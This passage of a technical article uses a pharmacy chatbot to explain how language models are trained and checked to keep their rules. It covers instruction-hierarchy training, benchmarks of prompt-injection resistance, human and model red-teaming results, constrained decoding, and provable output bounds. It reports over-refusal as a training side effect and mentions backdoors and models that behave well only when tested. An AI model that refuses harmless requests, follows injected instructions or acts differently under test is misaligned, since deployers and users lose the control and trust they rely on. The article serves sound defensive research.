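Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages of different rank and trained the model to respond as if to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranked one. Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training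 data contained no jailbreaks. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests, which the researchers expected to fix with more data.

OpenAI has since added a rank. Its system messages now hold the company's own policies, and a business such as the pharmacy writes a developer message, which ranks below them and above the user's. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define this ranking as a procedure. It starts with the set $S$ of every response the model could give and goes through the roles from the highest rank to the lowest. If a role's instructions allow the responses in $C$, the set shrinks to the overlap, provided there is one:

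$$S \leftarrow S \cap C \quad \text{when } S \cap C \text{ is not empty}$$

If the two sets have nothing in common, $S$ stays the same and that role's instructions have no effect.

The pharmacy's rules limit the allowed answers to short ones with no listed name and no dosing advice. A request for Spanish narrows them further. None of the allowed answers gives a dose, so a request for one would leave the set unchanged. Read literally, the formula keeps or drops all of a role's instructions together, so if a customer asked for a dose in Spanish, the request for Spanish would be dropped too. In the researchers' explanation, only the conflicting instructions are dropped, which is the more sensible reading.

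### Why the ranking is hard to train

The obvious method is to generate conversations that contain conflicts and reward the model for following the higher-ranked message. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a short account of the IH-Challenge project, lists several pitfalls, one of which is that a model may fail for reasons unrelated to rank. Suppose the pharmacy wants answers of exactly 83 words, a customer asks for a longer one, and the chatbot writes 90. The developer can't tell whether the chatbot followed the customer's request or miscounted, and penalizing the answer might mostly train it to count words.

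Many conflicts also require judgement, as with the ban on dosing advice, and judge models make mistakes even in simple cases. In one example from the project, the top-ranked instruction required a label in lower case, while a lower-ranked message called for a capital letter. The model correctly followed the top-ranked instruction and answered "positive", but the judge model ruled that it had followed the lower-ranked message.

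The third problem is that a reward based only on the pharmacy's rules would give full marks to a chatbot that refuses every question, because such a chatbot never gives dosing advice.

### How IH-Challenge works

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues designed their training tasks around these problems. Each task has a higher-ranked message with a rule, a short Python program that tests whether the response follows the rule, and a gap for a lower-ranked message. The rules are deliberately easy, such as including the word "kiwi", writing only valid JSON or never revealing a PIN, so a model that breaks one probably put the wrong message first rather than lacked the skill. A language model drafts each task and sample responses, some that should pass and some that should fail. The researchers keep the task only if its program sorts the samples correctly, and then they review it by hand.

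The test program depends only on the higher-ranked message. It checks whether the response contains the PIN, so it stays valid for any message that fills the gap, even one nobody has written yet. But this design leaves out constraints on meaning, such as the ban on dosing advice.

Some tasks have a single rule, and others combine two to six. Another group requires the model to find something in a message, such as the last city mentioned, and report it in a strict format. To discourage needless refusals, the researchers added requests that look forbidden but aren't, and they count refusing one as a failure. For example, the model may have a secret PIN, and the user asks for a made-up one for testing.

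During training, a second model without safety guardrails writes a message meant to make the first model break its rule. It tries the message on the current version of the first model, receives the program's result and revises, until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and the program's scores for those answers serve as the reward. The attacking model never changes, but its messages become harder to resist because it tests them on a model that is improving. The researchers also mix in ordinary tasks, such as writing, to protect the model's general abilities.

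The researchers applied the method to GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Robustness here means the share of prompts where the model follows the highest-ranked rule despite a conflict.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness, 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Robustness, system–user conflicts | 0.84 | 0.95 |
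| Robustness, developer–user conflicts | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Robustness, system–developer conflicts | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Failures on the 16 benchmarks fell from 15.9% to 5.9%. Several of them use tasks unlike the training tasks and need a model to judge the answers, so the training carried over to some rules that no program can test. This is the most encouraging result for the pharmacy. The safety result also suggests that the training carried over, since the training tasks contained no jailbreaks and the researchers measured no loss of helpfulness in the same kind of conversation.

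Training did not improve how the model handled conflicts between system and developer messages, and ordinary chat quality declined somewhat. The paper calls the decline a slight regression, while OpenAI lists the same figures under the heading "No capability regressions".

Another experiment confirmed that rewarding refusal can make a model less helpful even as its robustness improves. When the researchers left out the tasks that penalise refusal, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

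### What persistent attackers still achieved

Most of the benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can try something else when an attempt fails. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues therefore paid 127 people to attack the models repeatedly. For each combination of model and task type, those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers got GPT-5-Mini to break its rule in 36.2% of tasks and the trained model in 11.7%, even though they made about 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against GPT-5-Mini.

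Attacks on the trained model succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts. A pharmacy that reviewed a random sample of hostile messages would see a rate near this lower figure, but a customer who keeps trying has a chance of success closer to the higher one. Having the same model inspect each answer as a guard reduced successful attacks to 7.1% of tasks.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against the finished chatbot, which was kept fixed. The attacker's success rate started low and kept rising, though a guard slowed the rise.

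These results show how far adversarial training can support a claim about safety. Write $q(a)$ for the probability that the trained model breaks its rule when the lower-ranked message is $a$, and $A$ for the set of attacks that somebody has tried. Then

$$\max_{a \in A} q(a) \;\le\; \sup_{a} q(a)$$

where the right-hand side covers every possible message. Training reduces $q$ for the attacks that the attacking model finds, and the tests on held-out attacks are good evidence that it also does so for similar ones. But a search for attacks can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst attack found. If every attack in $A$ fails, some other message may still succeed. The pharmacy could reasonably claim that its chatbot resists attacks like those tried, from people with similar skill and patience. Resistance to all attacks would take a proved worst-case bound, and there are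 theoretical arguments that training alone can never supply one.

### Making compliance a condition of training

IH-Challenge rewards the model for keeping the higher-ranked rule, and relies on separate tasks to keep it useful. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, put both aims into one objective and give them different status. A judge model scores each response twice on a scale from 0 to 1. The score $r_{\text{sys}}$ measures compliance with the system message and ignores the user's request, while $r_{\text{user}}$ measures how well the response meets the request and ignores the system message. Training then tries to solve

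$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{user}}] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{sys}}] \ge \tau$$

The model should please the user as much as possible while keeping its average compliance score at or above a threshold $\tau$, which the researchers set at 0.7.

To enforce the condition they use a multiplier $\lambda$, a standard device in constrained optimisation. As in GRPO, each score becomes an advantage within a group of responses. The two advantages then combine as

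$$A = A_{\text{user}} + \lambda A_{\text{sys}}$$

and after each step the multiplier changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda - \eta\,(\bar r_{\text{sys}} - \tau)\right)$$

where $\bar r_{\text{sys}}$ is the average compliance score of the latest responses and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. When compliance is below the threshold, $\lambda$ rises and rule-keeping counts for more.

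Suppose a customer asks how many painkillers she can take, and the chatbot writes two answers. One gives a number and gets the higher user score, while the other refers her to the pharmacist and gets the higher compliance score. In a group of two, the higher score always becomes an advantage of 1 and the lower an advantage of −1. The compliance advantage is multiplied by $\lambda$, so the answer with the number gets $1 - \lambda$ in total and the referral gets $\lambda - 1$. Training makes the answer with the number more likely as long as $\lambda$ is below 1. If average compliance stays under 0.7, $\lambda$ keeps rising until it passes 1, and training then makes the referral more likely. Once compliance exceeds 0.7, $\lambda$ falls and the user score counts for more again.

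Chen, Luo and colleagues trained five open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,800 prompts and tested them on 200 others, about half of which contained a conflict. On the conflicting prompts, HIPO raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's compliance score from 0.60 to 0.70 and its user score from 0.27 to 0.72. Training a Llama model for compliance alone raised its compliance score to 0.85 but lowered its user score to 0.21. Training the smallest model to imitate good examples raised its compliance score only from 0.56 to 0.60. HIPO therefore gave the researchers more precise control over how much helpfulness to give up for compliance.

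The method constrains only the average compliance score, although the paper describes it as guaranteeing compliance with the system prompt. A model that scores 1 on seven prompts out of ten and 0 on the other three meets the condition exactly. Even with $\tau$ at 0.99, the model could fail completely on one prompt in a hundred, and that prompt could be the one about painkillers. The average is also taken over training prompts, so it can be lower on new ones. Phi-3, one of the five models, scored 0.68 on the held-out conflicts. A judge model assigns the scores, so training teaches the model to follow the rule as the judge interprets it. Chen, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint holds only in expectation and suggest intervening during generation for highly adversarial cases.

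### Conflicts between whole tasks

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, looked for gaps in the training data instead. They divide a task into goals, which specify what to accomplish, and constraints, which limit how to do it. In "summarise this paper in exactly three bullet points", the summary is the goal and the number of bullets is a constraint. They found that IH-Challenge and HieraSuite, a training set from NVIDIA, contained conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

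To create the missing kind, they paired text-processing instructions that apply to each other. In one example, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user's message tells it to swap capitals and small letters in the system message. The model should treat the user's message as text to process and put it between the tags. If $T_i$ is the operation in system message $s_i$ and $T_j$ the operation in user message $u_j$, the right and wrong responses are

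$$y^{+} = T_i(u_j), \qquad y^{-} = T_j(s_i)$$

A Python program computes both, so the method needs no judge. The researchers made 9,544 such pairs and trained on them with direct preference optimization.

They then tested the models on four benchmarks covering quite different tasks, such as tool use and protecting confidential information. They calculated a resistance rate by dividing a model's performance under conflict by its performance on the same task without conflict, so a model that drops from 90% to 45% has a rate of 50%. Training raised the average rate by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. That is a large effect for artificial examples that few real users would write. Average performance without conflicts changed little (+1.7 and −1.1 points, respectively).

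Training on the new pairs together with 6,306 pairs from HieraSuite raised the rates by 18.0 and 10.5 points compared with training on the HieraSuite pairs alone. The combined set was two and a half times as large, so the extra data may explain part of the gain.

These examples train a model to treat the lower-ranked message as text to process. That is right for a web page the chatbot has looked up, but a customer's message usually contains a request the chatbot should carry out. In a small fraction of cases the resistance rate went above 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. The researchers read this as over-defence and recommend mixing in examples without conflicts. They did not test attackers who adapt to the trained model, and IH-Challenge's largest remaining weakness was against such attackers.

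### How existing models handle conflicts

The studies above mostly tested models that their own researchers had trained. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 configurations of existing models, five times each, on 2,323 conflict scenarios. On average, the models kept the system message's rule against the user in 84.6% of cases. They succeeded in 96.6% of cases when the user's request was compatible with the rule, so the conflict accounts for most of the failures.

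The researchers also varied how strictly the system message stated the rule. At the first level, the message stated the rule plainly. At the second, it added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. At the third, it also prescribed the wording of a refusal. The table gives compliance rates in per cent.

| Model | Plain rule | Reinforced rule | Reinforced rule and set refusal |
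|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | 98.8 | 95.8 |
| GLM 5 | 80.1 | 99.1 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1 | 88.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1 | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| Mean of all 32 | 78.3 | 93.2 | 85.0 |

Reinforcing the rule helped a great deal, but the strictest version scored lower on average than the middle one. Under the strictest version, a response passed only if it kept the original rule and also gave the prescribed refusal, so a chatbot that withheld the dose but declined in its own words would fail. McCauley and colleagues point out that the drop therefore doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often. For the pharmacy, the results favour adding a sentence that tells the chatbot to ignore attempts to override its rules, but not a scripted refusal, which is another instruction it could fail to follow.

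Compliance also varied by the kind of rule. Models followed restrictions on topic and stance in 93.8% of cases, but followed a ban on using any tool in only 53.2%. They did slightly worse when fulfilling an ordinary-looking request would break a rule (83.1%) than when the user openly asked them to break it (85.8%). An honest customer asking about her tablets may therefore test a model's compliance as much as a hostile one does.

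Tool outputs were a greater weakness. Models resisted instructions hidden in them in 69.6% of cases, and warnings in the system message helped some models far more than others. Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite both resisted about 31% of the time without a warning, but with the most detailed warning Grok reached 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%. Models that kept the system message's rule when users asked otherwise were usually better at resisting instructions in tool outputs too, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.83. Grok 4.20 was one exception, scoring 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tool outputs. If the pharmacy's chatbot looks things up on the web, a good score on customer conflicts is therefore encouraging but doesn't replace a separate test with tool outputs.

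A model may also score highly for reasons other than a message's rank. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models and found that some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and others showed no effect of role. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated the effect of a message's role from that of its place in the conversation by sending the same instructions to 14 open models in different ways. When a deployer's rule at the start conflicted with a later instruction, every Qwen model followed the later instruction in most cases. The gpt-oss models, two open OpenAI models trained on the hierarchy, followed the deployer's rule in most of the cases where they followed either instruction.

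Even so, when the task involved tools or files, models followed a rule placed first less often when it came as a real system or developer message than when it came as a user message with a label naming its source. This held for every model, including gpt-oss. The conflicts were mostly harmless, such as which of two naming styles to use, so the rates may differ for rules about safety. The models also rarely mentioned that their instructions conflicted. Using a keyword search, Laddha and colleagues found that models flagged the conflict or hedged in at most 2.92% of replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, so a deployer reading the other replies would see no sign that a rule had been overridden.

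## Enforcing the rules while the text is generated

In August 2024 OpenAI released Structured Outputs, a feature for developers who need answers that another program can read. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields the answer must contain and the type of value that belongs in each. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that an older model, gpt-4-0613, scored below 40% on a test of complex schemas, while a new one, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained to understand complicated schemas, scored 93%. OpenAI judged that this was still not reliable enough for developers to build robust applications, so it added constrained decoding, and the score rose to 100%.

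These figures illustrate the case for enforcing a rule with software wherever software can express it. Constrained decoding gives rule-breaking tokens probability zero. It works the same way for every prompt because the set of allowed tokens depends only on the rule and the text generated so far. A customer who argues with the chatbot may change the model's probabilities but can't add a token to that set. For a rule that a program can test, this amounts to a worst-case bound with $\varepsilon = 0$.

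### From a rule to a mask

The software first turns the rule into an automaton, a set of states connected by arrows, each labeled with the tokens that lead from one state to the next. Suppose the pharmacy's order page has a field for the waiting time, which must hold one or more digits followed by the word "days". The automaton allows only digits in its starting state. After a digit it allows another digit or "days", and after "days" it allows only the end marker.

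At each step the model computes its usual probabilities. Suppose that at the first step these are 0.5 for "3", 0.1 for "2" and 0.4 for "About". The software sets the probability of "About" to zero, which engineers call masking, and divides the other two by their sum, 0.6. That leaves about 0.83 for "3" and 0.17 for "2". After drawing a token, the software follows the matching arrow and applies the next state's mask.

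A finite automaton cannot match brackets nested to any depth, because it would need new states for every level. OpenAI therefore converts each schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves, so that a section of a web page may contain further sections. The conversion takes under ten seconds for a typical new schema and up to a minute for a complex one, after which OpenAI reuses the result. The grammar is defined over symbols such as brackets and numbers, but a token may contain part of a symbol or several symbols. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) identifies this mismatch as the main source of complexity in building such software.

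The mask guarantees that any text that reaches the end marker satisfies the rule. The software allows a token only if at least one valid text begins with everything written so far plus that token, and it allows the end marker only when the text is already valid.

Software that enforces several rules has to consider them together. Suppose one program enforces the pharmacy's limit of 100 words and another requires its phone number at the end. If the chatbot has written 100 words without giving the number, the first program allows only the end marker and the second forbids it, so the chatbot has no permitted next token. A single automaton for both rules would have forced the chatbot to give the number before it reached the limit.

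OpenAI lists several exceptions to its guarantee. The model may refuse an unsafe request and return a refusal instead of the requested fields. Generation may reach the output length limit and stop partway through the JSON. Structured Outputs supports only part of the schema language, and an answer may break the schema if the model calls several functions at once. A field may also hold a wrong value of the right type, such as a mistaken number in a calculation.

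A masked model may also never finish. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, point out that it can keep opening brackets without completing a valid text, even though the mask permits each step. Developers can prevent this by building the token limit into the automaton, which then allows an opening bracket only while there is room to close it. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) presents a method that guarantees the output will satisfy the rules within a given token budget, provided the rules are written as finite automata.

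### How masking distorts the model's choices

Suppose a text can begin with token $a$, which the model gives probability 0.9, or token $b$, which it gives 0.1. Writing freely, the model produces a valid text only 1% of the time after $a$ and 90% of the time after $b$. Without a mask, then, 0.9% of all its texts would be valid and begin with $a$, and 9% would be valid and begin with $b$, so $b$ would begin about 91% of the valid texts. But the mask allows both tokens, since each can lead to a valid text, and the software picks $a$ 90% of the time. It then has to force a continuation that the model would almost never have written.

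The missing quantity is the chance that a token leads to a valid text. Write $\Phi(y_n)$ for the probability that the model, writing freely after token $y_n$, would finish with a valid text, and $A$ for the set of allowed tokens. To reproduce the model's own distribution over valid texts, the software would have to draw each token with probability

$$\frac{p(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})\,\Phi(y_n)}{\sum_{t \in A} p(t \mid x, y_{<n})\,\Phi(t)}$$

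For $b$ this gives $0.09 / 0.099$, or about 0.91. Masking leaves out $\Phi$, as though every allowed token were equally likely to lead to a valid output. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) pointed out this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* and proposed a correction. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking is exact only if $\Phi$ is the same for all allowed tokens.

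They also measured the distortion as the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. It runs from 0 to 1, and for the first token in the example it is about 0.81. For Qwen3-8B and small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid texts, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For balanced brackets it reached 0.996, because without a mask the model had about one chance in ten million of writing a valid sequence. The researchers chose these artificial languages so that they could list every valid text, and the values for ordinary schemas may differ.

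In free text the damage can be easy to see. In an example from *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024), a program that only masks had to end a sentence with "in the park" and produced text ending in "an heavily secured.in the park". The pharmacy's problem could be less visible. If "Anna Berg" is on its list of names, the mask allows "Anna" and then blocks "Berg", so the chatbot may supply another surname, which obeys the rule but refers the customer to somebody who doesn't exist.

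### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards invalid texts. The remaining texts follow the model's own distribution over valid texts exactly. The expected number of attempts is one over the probability of a valid text, as *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes, so the example above would take about ten. For many structured formats, fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. Rejection sampling is also the basis of some proved bounds for outputs that no grammar can describe.

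CARS, a method by Parys and colleagues, reduces the waste without giving up exactness. It checks each text the model writes and records every invalid continuation the model could have taken along the way. It then subtracts the probability of those continuations from later draws, so the model never tries them again. On a task of writing test files for database software, a simpler method that recorded only the actual failures still rejected more than 99% of texts after 1,000 samples in some cases. CARS lowered the rejection rate to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples. This helps a developer who wants many outputs for one prompt, but a pharmacy chatbot would have little to reuse because it gets a new question each time.

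Other methods keep every output valid but reach the right distribution only after many samples. The best known, ASAp, from Park and colleagues, starts with an overestimate of $\Phi$ and lowers it as it finds dead ends. It can take thousands of samples to begin converging, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). Parys and colleagues object that users of such methods have no principled way to tell when to stop, and that the early samples can be badly biased.

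A faster option is to estimate $\Phi$ in advance with a simpler model. Zhang and colleagues do this in Ctrl-G by training a hidden Markov model on text from the language model. A hidden Markov model moves between a fixed number of hidden states (32,768 in Ctrl-G). Each state depends only on the previous one, and each token depends only on the current state. These restrictions make it a much cruder model of language, but they also let the software add up the probabilities of all possible endings.

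Let $z$ be the hidden state, $s$ the state of the automaton and $\delta(s,w)$ the automaton's state after token $w$. The probability $V_t(z,s)$ that the finished text will be valid is then

$$V_t(z,s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_{w} p(w \mid z')\, V_{t+1}\big(z', \delta(s,w)\big)$$

At the last position, $V$ is 1 if the automaton accepts the text and 0 if it doesn't. The software fills in the values backwards from there. During generation, it multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the estimate of $\Phi$ from these values. The rule still holds exactly, because a token with no valid continuation gets an estimate of zero, but the distribution is only as accurate as the hidden Markov model's estimates.

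In Zhang and colleagues' main test, models continued a story or filled a gap in one, sometimes with required phrases or a range of lengths. Ctrl-G, running on a 7-billion-parameter model, met the constraints every time, while GPT-4 met them in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. Human raters, who did not know the constraints, rated quality higher on average for GPT-4's continuations (4.40 out of 5 against 4.08) and for Ctrl-G's insertions (3.67 against 3.44). Enforcing the constraints therefore did little harm to quality in this test, but each system chose its answer from 128 samples, which would be impractical for most chatbots.

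Ctrl-G needs a deterministic automaton, in which each token leads to exactly one state, and some short rules need an exponentially large one. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, use automata in which a token may lead to several states, which keeps them small. Exact calculation is then infeasible in general, so they estimate the result by random sampling, in polynomial time and with a proved limit on the error. But the limit applies to the hidden Markov model's probabilities, so it doesn't bound how far the output is from the language model's own distribution. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to automata with a stack, which can match nested brackets.

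Nie and colleagues explain why even a good estimate of $\Phi$ may not be enough. Suppose the estimate is wrong by at most $\delta$ for every allowed token, and let $\bar\Phi$ be the average of $\Phi$ under masking. They prove that the distance between the resulting next-token distribution and the correct one is then at most

$$\frac{\delta}{\bar\Phi - \delta}$$

In the example $\bar\Phi$ is 0.099, so an error of 0.01 means the distance is at most about 0.11. If $\bar\Phi$ were 0.02, the same error would give a bound of 1, which rules nothing out. Corrections are therefore hardest to guarantee when the model rarely writes valid text, which is also when masking does the most damage.

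Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, learned the correction from examples. For each grammar, they had the language model write 1,000 texts without a mask, then trained a small model to predict from the parser's state and the next token whether a text would be valid. The correction only reweights tokens that the mask already allows, so the output is still guaranteed to follow the grammar. On 14 grammars for short logical expressions, the correction brought the output on average four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did. It took 2.5 to 3.6 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. The researchers capped ASAp at 100 samples per grammar, so it might have been more accurate with more. Results on four database queries were mixed, and plain masking came closest on one.

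A developer can also train the model with the mask on. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the better texts that the model writes. Since the reward depends on the whole text, training can steer the model away from openings that the mask would force into a bad ending.

### How much of a schema the software enforces

The guarantee depends on software that enforces exactly what the developer asked for. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software, and tested six constrained-decoding engines on them. They ran the four open engines with a small Llama model. The other two were OpenAI's and Google's services, which use those companies' own models, so the results aren't directly comparable. The table gives the percentage of all schemas for which each engine produced valid output, and the percentage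 among the schemas it accepted. The hard schemas come from GitHub and have 100 to 500 fields.

| Engine | Function calls, all | Function calls, accepted | Hard schemas, all | Hard schemas, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 90 | 90 | 13 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 98 | 41 | 69 |
| Llamacpp | 95 | 97 | 39 | 63 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 93 | 28 | 41 |
| Outlines | 95 | 96 | 3 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 100 | 9 | 100 |

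OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but it produced valid output for nearly all of those. Geng and colleagues interpret this as a conservative strategy of supporting only the features that the provider can enforce reliably. On medium-sized GitHub schemas, however, its output was valid for only 92% of those it accepted, below its perfect score on OpenAI's own test.

The open engines accepted more schemas and failed more often. Some of those failures were only timeouts. Each engine had 40 seconds to prepare a schema and 40 to generate the output, and running out of time explains most of Outlines' low scores. Other failures occurred because the engine translated the schema inexactly. On an official test suite with 45 categories of schema features, XGrammar let through at least one invalid example in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in one. An engine can also be too strict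 and block answers that the schema permits. Testing cannot rule out such errors, because a schema may allow infinitely many texts.

Large schemas were still a problem in 2026. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from documents. Each mode supported only a subset of the schema language, and some schemas were rejected. For company filings, which needed a schema with 369 fields, none of the output was valid, with or without enforcement.

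### What enforcement does to the content

Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding slightly improved the answers themselves. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. Results on two other reasoning tasks improved by at most 3.3 points. The required format put a reasoning field before the answer field, so the model could still work through the problem in free text. Some earlier studies found that enforced formats made answers worse, but researchers disagree about whether the cause was the formats or badly written prompts and schemas.

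Later results vary widely between models. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcement helped weaker models, but the one-shot accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a large open model, fell from 92.5% with plain JSON to 35.0%. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) links the benefit to how well the enforced language matches the one the task requires. When the match was good, a 2-billion-parameter model gained more than a 32-billion-parameter one. Similarly, in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), for every model, a grammar made from the specific schema beat a general JSON grammar, which beat no enforcement. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that such measurements describe a whole system of model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validator. A developer who changes any of these should therefore test again.

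A valid format is weak evidence that the values in it are right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models. All of them passed its JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. The benchmark also compared three of the models with and without schema enforcement on 115 items based on audio. Enforcement changed the accuracy of the values by −0.7 to +3.3 points. It raised the JSON pass rate by almost ten points for two Gemini models, but lowered it from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. A mask that worked as designed would not lower the pass rate, so the cause was probably one of the exceptions, such as a truncated answer or an unsupported schema feature.

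### What the pharmacy can enforce

The list of forbidden names suits constrained decoding well. A standard algorithm builds an automaton that detects any name on the list, and swapping its accepting and rejecting states gives one that accepts only texts without those names. The automaton should read characters rather than tokens, because a model can often spell the same name with different tokens.

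But the automaton blocks only the exact strings on the list. The chatbot could still write "A. Berg", put hyphens between the letters of the name or mention "the pharmacist who works on Tuesdays". The pharmacy can add more spellings, though each addition may block harmless text. For example, if it bans the surname "Rose" in any capitalisation, the chatbot can no longer recommend rose water.

Cutting an answer off at 100 words may remove a warning from the end. An automaton that counts words and accepts only text ending in a full stop avoids half-finished sentences. Masking alone doesn't prepare the model for the limit, so the last sentence may still end abruptly. Lookahead like Ctrl-G's would make the model more likely to finish in time.

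Since no automaton can recognise dosing advice in free text, the pharmacy could restrict the chatbot to approved answers. A pharmacist would write 50 of them, and the mask would let the chatbot output only the number of one. Each answer would have to be safe after any question, which rules out a bare "Yes", since a customer might have asked whether to take two tablets. The chatbot could then never give dosing advice, but it could still choose the wrong answer, and it would have no useful answer to questions the pharmacist had not foreseen. If the pharmacy wants the chatbot to write its own answers, it has to rely on training for this rule, or on a guard that judges each finished answer and can be wrong.

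## Bounds that hold for every prompt

A worst-case bound covers every prompt, including attacks that testing misses because nobody thought of them. Constrained decoding gives the pharmacy such a bound for its list of names, but not for its ban on dosing advice. For constraints on meaning, such as that ban, researchers have built guards with a proven limit on their errors.

### The case for proof and its critics

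Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of safety-critical AI systems should have to supply guarantees that testing alone cannot give. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A malicious developer could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that testers would be very unlikely to find. A system might also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. The paper compares AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

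The guaranteed safe AI programme combines a specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the system's actions lead to effects, and the verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. For the pharmacy, the specification might be that no customer takes a harmful dose because of an answer. The world model would have to describe how customers read and act on answers.

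Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that proofs will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Proofs need fully specified rules, which sciences such as chemistry and biology lack.

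*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the position paper's contributors, calls these the two most substantive critiques its author knew of. Under the programme's definition, a guarantee can be weaker than a complete proof of safety. It can be a sound upper bound on the probability of harm or, where nobody can prove one, an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing power grows. But these weaker guarantees also depend on the world model, so they don't answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection.

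Emde and colleagues make a narrower claim that does not require a world model. Their method limits the probability that a chatbot will produce certain texts, regardless of their effect on a reader.

### A guide that never receives the prompt

For the health chatbot that Emde and colleagues use as their example, the forbidden set $F$ contains texts on other subjects, such as plans for tax fraud. It leaves out harmless nonsense, since nobody has a reason to extract it. Write $M(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the whole system, guard included, returns the text $y$ for the prompt $x$. An atomic certificate is a limit on this probability for one text:

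$$M(y \mid x) \le \varepsilon_y \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

A domain certificate applies one limit, $\varepsilon$, to every text in $F$. In practice, the researchers set $\varepsilon$ to the largest $\varepsilon_y$ in their finite sample of forbidden texts, so a single text with a large $\varepsilon_y$ can weaken the whole certificate.

Nobody can check every prompt, so Emde and colleagues add a second, much smaller language model, the guide $G$, trained from scratch only on text from the permitted subject. The guide assigns a probability $G(y)$ to an answer $y$ without receiving the prompt, so the prompt cannot change that probability. Ideally, $G(y)$ would be zero for every forbidden text, but in practice it is small and positive.

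The method, called VALID, compares the two models. The chatbot's model writes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens, to which it assigned the probability $p(y \mid x)$. The software accepts the answer if

$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

where $k$ is a threshold that the developer sets. The chatbot's model may thus give an answer a higher probability than the guide does, but only by a factor of $2^k$ per token on average. If the answer fails, the model writes another, up to $T$ attempts in all, and after that the chatbot declines to answer.

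The threshold grows with the length of the answer because the ratio does. If the chatbot's model gives each token twice the probability that the guide gives it, the ratio doubles with every token, and a fixed threshold would reject long answers only because they are long.

### Why the bound holds

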